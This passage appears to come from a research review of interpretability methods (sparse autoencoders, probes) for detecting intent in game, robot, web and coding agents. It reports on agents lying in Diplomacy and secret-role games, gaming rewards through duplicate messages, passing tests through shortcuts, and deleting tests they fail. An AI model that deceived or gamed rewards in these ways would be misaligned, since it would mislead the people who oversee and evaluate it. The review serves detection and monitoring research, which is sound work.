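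Length may also have contributed. The agent earned points for sending messages, which rewarded writing more, and a sum grows with the amount of text. About 60% of features rose with training, and combining sums with rank correlation produced the largest share of hypotheses that passed the later checks.

Finally, a language model described the candidate features and rated each from 1 to 5 for how much it would help someone understand the agent. The model then grouped those rated 3 or higher into broader hypotheses, which the paper calls Meta-Features. For example, it combined four features, including ones for Napoleon, empire and royal titles, into the hypothesis that the agent increasingly adopts an imperial persona.

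For comparison, the researchers also produced hypotheses without an SAE. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each game and then each batch, and Claude Opus 4.5 proposed trends from the batch summaries. These hypotheses described changes over longer stretches of play, such as growing hostility to Germany. A 1,024-token window holds about 2% of a game, so when a feature activates on a betrayal, the window usually won't include the promise that the agent broke.

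### Ratings and prediction tests

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated whether each hypothesis in a sample was helpful and whether it was interpretable. In a separate test, language models picked the later of two 250-token passages, one from the first five batches and one from the last five, once without a hypothesis and once with it. McNemar's test compared how many wrong answers the hypothesis corrected with how many right answers it made wrong.

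| Source of hypotheses | Rated helpful | Rated interpretable | Significantly improved the judges' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 |
| Language-model summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 |

The 26 out of 29 is less impressive than it looks because the way the researchers chose passages helped the judges. For a hypothesis that imperial titles increase, they took the late passage from text where the feature was active but chose the early one at random. A judge who knows the hypothesis only has to find the passage with the titles, and would succeed even if titles were equally common throughout training. The result therefore mostly confirms that the description fits the feature. When both passages were random, the average improvement from single features fell only from 8 to 7 percentage points, but the published comparison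 doesn't include grouped features.

The largest reported gain was 53 points, for mid-thought self-correction with the cue "Wait—", followed by 46.8 points for the imperial persona. To validate their features, Yan and colleagues counted 20 to 50 keywords for each one and found that the counts closely tracked the feature's strength over training. This confirms that the features respond to something real in the text, but it also suggests that a word count would have shown much the same trend for these features, which is a poor sign for generality.

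The hypothesis closest to intent, proposing pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers, came from the summaries. It improved the judges' answers by 26.7 points, but the p-value was 0.653. Three judges on 50 pairs would give 150 answers, enough to make a gain that large clearly significant. This hypothesis must therefore have had far fewer usable passages, so the result is inconclusive. A 250-token passage is also unlikely to contain both the pact and the secret plan.

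In a second user study, 32 volunteers made the same early-or-late judgment for 18 hypotheses and did worse than the language models. They were right 48% of the time without a hypothesis. They did better than that with eight of the hypotheses and worse with the other ten.

| Hypothesis | Source | Accuracy with the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the map into "my territory" and "your domain" | Features | 100% |
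| Increasing hostility to Germany | Summaries | 89% |
| Imperial persona | Features | 83% |
| Reflecting on its own manipulation | Features | 60% |
| Formal non-aggression pacts | Features | 33% |
| Increasing deception in diplomacy | Summaries | 25% |
| Foreign-language diplomacy | Features | 20% |

The researchers conclude that features which seem interesting can be worse than useless to people. The direction of that conclusion is plausible, but the individual figures are very uncertain because the study collected only 277 answers, or about eight per hypothesis after excluding answers given without one. If the 25% for deception means two right out of eight, ordinary guessing would do that badly about one time in six. The most helpful hypotheses describe phrases that a person can see in a short passage.

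### Giving the hypotheses to a new agent

Yan and colleagues tested whether the behaviours help an agent win by adding ten of them, with three examples of each, to the system prompt of an untrained Qwen3 playing France. The average score rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65. The paper reports ten games per condition and a t-statistic of 2.91 (p = 0.006). But if the published spreads (2.24 and 8.06) are standard deviations, ten games per condition would give a t of about 2.06, which just misses the usual 5% threshold. Twenty games per condition would give the reported 2.91.

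Two of the ten behaviours, hostility to Germany and calculated risk-taking, match hypotheses from the summaries, although the paper attributes all ten to the features. The experiment also didn't test a prompt with other advice for comparison, so the gain could come from the 30 examples of a trained agent's play. It changed the agent's instructions, not its activations, so it doesn't meet the intervention test.

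The prompt also shows that a strategic label can fit its examples loosely. One of the three examples under "Machiavellian Self-Reflection" is a public message to all powers stating France's territorial interests. It contains no reflection or evident manipulation.

Two case studies in the paper come closer to practical monitoring. In one, a classifier using 20 features could distinguish the successful run from the failed one three batches before their rewards diverged. The signal came from a single feature that responded to correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game. This early warning was useful, but counting successful tool calls might have provided it too.

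The other concerns reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what its designers wanted. The researchers used features to find that the agent was sending duplicate messages, which earned points, and had begun writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A text search confirmed both. The researchers interpret this as a rewarded habit spreading to a similar action. Collecting points alone would not explain the diary entries, so the case shows that an agent can appear to be scheming when it isn't.

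Researchers could use the game Diplomacy to test for an agent's motives, because the agent keeps a diary and submits orders that they can compare with its promises. They could pair similar offers whose diary entries show different plans, hide the diary from the model under study, and check whether the agent's own activations differ. Yan and colleagues used only the agent's text, and they describe causal relationships as largely untested.

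### Robot features tied to movement events

Robot policies are easier to study in some ways, because each episode either succeeds or fails. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Each movement affects the next image, so researchers can change a feature and let the effects build up over a whole episode, which is called a closed-loop intervention.

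In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) define events from the path of the robot's hand, without using the SAE. An algorithm picks the fewest points that reproduce the path when joined by straight lines. These points tend to fall where the movement changes, such as at a grasp or a release. The researchers group similar points from different episodes of a task and keep the groups that appear in at least half of the episodes.

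Their SAEs encode each token separately, and the researchers pool over tokens only later, when they rank features. For the event-aligned ranking, they take a short window around each event, subtract the feature's average over that window, and check whether the remainder looks like a pulse, a step up or a step down. Two other rankings use the feature's mean strength, either in the windows or over the whole task. The researchers then zero the top features one at a time and average the robot's success rate over those features.

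| Model and layer | No change | Event-aligned | Mean near events | Mean over task | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, features that change at events are much more influential than features that are strong on average. The top features under these two rankings overlap by only about 5%, so ranking by the mean over an episode would have missed most of the influential ones. Mean-pooled text features could have the same problem if an agent's decisions also show up as brief changes.

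In the other rows, the effect depends heavily on where researchers intervene. π0.5 has a backbone that processes images and language, and an action expert that produces movements. Removing one feature from the backbone barely affects performance, while removing almost any highly ranked feature from the action expert stops the robot working. This shows that the feature is necessary but gives little evidence of what it represents. Even in OpenVLA, zeroing an event-aligned feature hurt other tasks nearly as much as the task researchers selected it for, so these features probably support manipulation in general.

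A gentler experiment gives better evidence of a specific effect. Multiplying one action-expert feature by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and another feature added 7.2 cm on a second task. The robot succeeded in all 50 trials. The first feature came from the random sample, so the event ranking wasn't needed to find it. Both features change how the robot carries out a task, but neither has been linked to its reason for acting.

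Jin and colleagues also found that a high reconstruction score can be misleading. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance, yet the robot never succeeded when they replaced the activations with the reconstructions. Small errors changed its movements and accumulated. Their interventions therefore add only the change in the reconstruction to the original activations, which keeps everything the SAE missed.

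### Features that precede a failure

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, look for signs of failure while the robot can still recover. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten household tasks, and it succeeded in 51.6% of the runs. At each step, they averaged its first-layer activations over the image tokens and encoded the result. They then took each feature's mean over the last 40 steps and trained a classifier on these means to predict the outcome.

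To decide when a failure became unavoidable, they restored saved simulator states and let the policy continue from each several times. The point of no return is the first tested state after which no more than 10% of continuations are estimated to succeed. Before that point, the features separated failures from successes with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for raw activations, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely. With a low alarm threshold, the classifier warned of 88% of failures in time but raised an alarm in 64% of successful episodes. With a high threshold, these rates were 33% and 14%.

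Some of that ability could come from recognising the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove and in 80% of attempts to put a book in a caddy. A classifier that could only tell these two tasks apart would reach an AUC of 0.84 on them. The study's baseline doesn't control for this, because it ignores the task and always predicts the more common outcome. In terms of the four tests, detecting the topic can be mistaken for foresight whenever some topics are harder than others.

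To find individual features linked to failure, the researchers took the maximum of each feature's 40-step mean over each episode. Feature 480 is the clearest case. Of the 30 episodes where it was strongest, 29 failed, and they came from four tasks. In the examples the researchers inspected, the feature rose sharply and stayed high while the robot hung nearly motionless beside the object. The robot is recognisably stuck, which is useful to detect, but this may be a consequence of the failure, and the study includes no interventions.

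The maximum also favours failed episodes, just as it favours longer texts, because failures last longer. Every failure runs to the limit of 520 steps and has 481 windows of 40 steps, while a success after 250 steps has 211. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) similarly takes each feature's maximum over an episode, then compares the averages for failures and successes. Comparing equal numbers of steps from the start of each episode would remove this bias.

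### Decisions one step ahead

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes the robot features closest to intent. It names features from a list of concepts chosen in advance, some describing the current state ("bowl grasped") and others the upcoming action ("gripper closing next"). A feature gets a concept's name only if the concept is true nearly every time the feature is active, and keeps the name only if this still holds in new episodes. Many names also remained accurate on a held-out task.

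The researchers tested whether a feature affects the policy's actions by fixing it at a high value during an episode. For 12 of 14 movement concepts on OpenVLA, the share of steps in the named direction rose from 0–25% to 92–100%. Random features of the same strength did not steer the arm.

These features pass modest versions of three tests: they generalise to new episodes, they appear before the movement, and altering them changes the movement. However, they cover only a short time ahead. "The arm is going down next" is a decision about a movement that could be part of many different plans.

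Ahmed and colleagues also describe a case that resembles the motive test. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or chose to close too early. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is inactive, their system reports an early decision. This diagnosis is reasonable, but it relies on the feature names, and no evidence from outside the policy can confirm which explanation is right.

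For failure detection, they record whether each named feature is active, its average activity over three windows, and how often it switches on and off. On π0.5 this gave an AUC of 0.991, against 0.988 for raw activations, and half as many false alarms. The 0.991 isn't comparable with the 0.71 from Rogers and colleagues, because the failure examples here begin once the robot has dropped the object or fallen well behind successful episodes. The detector therefore mainly recognises failures already under way.

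Averaging tokens before encoding them may explain a disagreement about whether robot policies have general features. Swann and colleagues, in earlier work, averaged all the tokens of a frame and found that at most one feature in ten counted as general. The rest responded to a few particular episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues encode tokens separately and find many general features. They attribute the difference to averaging, but they also changed how they name features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

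In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) try to measure foresight directly. They sort features into memorised, reactive and predictive, partly by whether a feature's direction resembles the model's activations at later steps. The clearest predictive features came from policies that predict future images before acting. But most of a scene stays the same from one step to the next, so a feature for a stationary cup would also resemble later activations. A fair test should measure how much a feature adds to a prediction made from the current state.

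### From robots to web agents

Experiments on text agents lack several advantages of robot experiments. With a robot, researchers can identify events from the path of its hand, without interpreting any text, and can restart the simulator from any step. They could restart a coding agent from a saved copy of its files, but they can't restore a live website. Text agents also make plans that last longer than a single robot movement, and no label marks when a plan began.

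In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it browsed live websites and chose from a list of available actions. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, the model output an action that wasn't on the list. Often it was following a plan that didn't suit the page, such as using a search box that didn't exist.

A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these inventions with an AUC of 0.80, before the agent wrote anything. Adding a probe direction from a slightly later position corrected 85% of them and spoiled 7% of valid actions. The signal is therefore early and useful for intervention, but it generalizes poorly. Changing the action list from JSON to a numbered list greatly weakened both the prediction and the correction. The probe may also respond partly to pages that lack an expected search box, in which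 case it reflects the agent's situation more than its plan.

Pretrained SAE features did much worse. At layer 27, the features that best separated invented from valid actions mostly promoted words unrelated to the behaviour. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that dictionaries trained on ordinary text lack concepts such as tracking a goal, and recommend training on agent records. They encoded only the action list, so a dictionary that covered the agent's whole history might do better. They also found that in half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before. It could still recover its choice from the history when they corrupted the list, so a single step may not contain the information that explains it.

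### Deception, coding agents and long conversations

In *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), features labelled as deception were unreliable signs of a model's intent to deceive. The study gave 38 models a made-up game record in which the model secretly led one faction and the other players demanded to know its allegiance. Every model lied at least once. In Gemma, one secrecy feature was reliably active, but features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies. Turning features up or down could stop Llama-3.3-70B from mentioning bananas, but doing this to more than 100 deception-related features didn't stop it lying.

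A plausible explanation is that these labels describe text about deception, such as news reports of political falsehoods, but a model can lie without writing about lies. The game also assigns a role in which lying is the winning move, so the model may represent the situation as play. The study is preliminary, with 2 to 30 trials per model, and its failed interventions don't rule out an unlabelled feature or a combination of features.

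In a second experiment, the researchers averaged features over responses to 149 insider-trading prompts and compared responses that made the trade with refusals. The two groups separated clearly. But the top features were for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and trade-execution code. A response that places an order contains a quantity and trading code, so these features can identify the outcome without any information about intent.

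Later work gives little reason to expect better results from per-token dictionaries. On most data sets in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), SAE features from Gemma-2-27B detected lies about as well as raw activations or slightly worse. But they improved some probes in cases where pressure to cause harm overlapped with deception.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains SAEs on activations from two fine-tuned versions of a model, one trained on examples of reward hacking and the other on ordinary instructions. It then converts the token-level features into one score per response. The two models also differ in style and other behavior, so a classifier could tell them apart using differences unrelated to reward hacking.

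Most work on long conversations has not aimed to identify strategy or intent. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) uses a TopK SAE to match a written search strategy with relevant turns in a long dialogue, which helps retrieve statements but doesn't reveal the speaker's intent. The earlier trace of a 14-turn conversation and the monitoring of agent records for hidden instructions both rely on a reader model, so neither shows why the original system acted as it did.

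No published study appears to have applied a dictionary trained on spans to coding agents. No feature reported so far passes all four tests, and none of the experiments described here includes a proper motive test.

### Why labels for intent are scarce

Most of these studies need a label to find or check a feature, but researchers can't observe intent directly. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026), a study of software-engineering agents, states that recorded runs alone don't reveal goals or strategic choices. An agent's written reasoning may help, but it can omit the real reason or give a reason constructed afterwards. Researchers therefore label something they can observe instead.

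*Cyclic Ablation* (2025) uses an instruction as a stand-in for intent, defining deception as giving a false answer when a prompt asks for one. Its dataset contains 1,000 true and 1,000 deceptive statements written by GPT-4. This definition makes labelling easy, but a model that gives a false answer on request is obeying its user, so a feature that separates the two sets may represent either falsehood or compliance with an unusual request.

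Outcomes are the other common substitute, but they can mislead because an honest agent can fail a hard task and a dishonest one can pass it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes coding agents whose final patch passes the tests even though they didn't reach it through legitimate debugging. Its monitor therefore checks the full record of commands, network access and edits.

Agents can also succeed by accident. *AgentLens* (2026) examined 2,614 runs by coding agents and found that, on the 47 tasks it could score, 10.7% of passing runs reached a correct result through a weak process. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model. Training a feature to separate passing from failing runs would group these runs with good work, and this error would be much larger for some models than for others.

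*HACKTRACE* (2026) improves on this by labelling a coding agent's attempted shortcuts, whether or not they succeed. Its monitor learns to recognise these attempts from the internal states the agent computes while writing. It reaches an AUC of 0.997 and adds 8 milliseconds. Labelling attempts is an advance for monitoring, but the labels still describe behaviour, and an agent might take a shortcut because it misunderstood the task.

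Researchers could create better labels by training agents with different known goals that lead to the same action in one situation and different actions later. For example, one coding agent might delete outdated tests to keep a project tidy, while another deletes any test it fails. Both would delete an outdated test that they fail, and a feature should tell the two agents apart even then. Separately trained agents would also differ in ways unrelated to their goals, so the feature would need to distinguish new pairs of agents trained with the same two goals.
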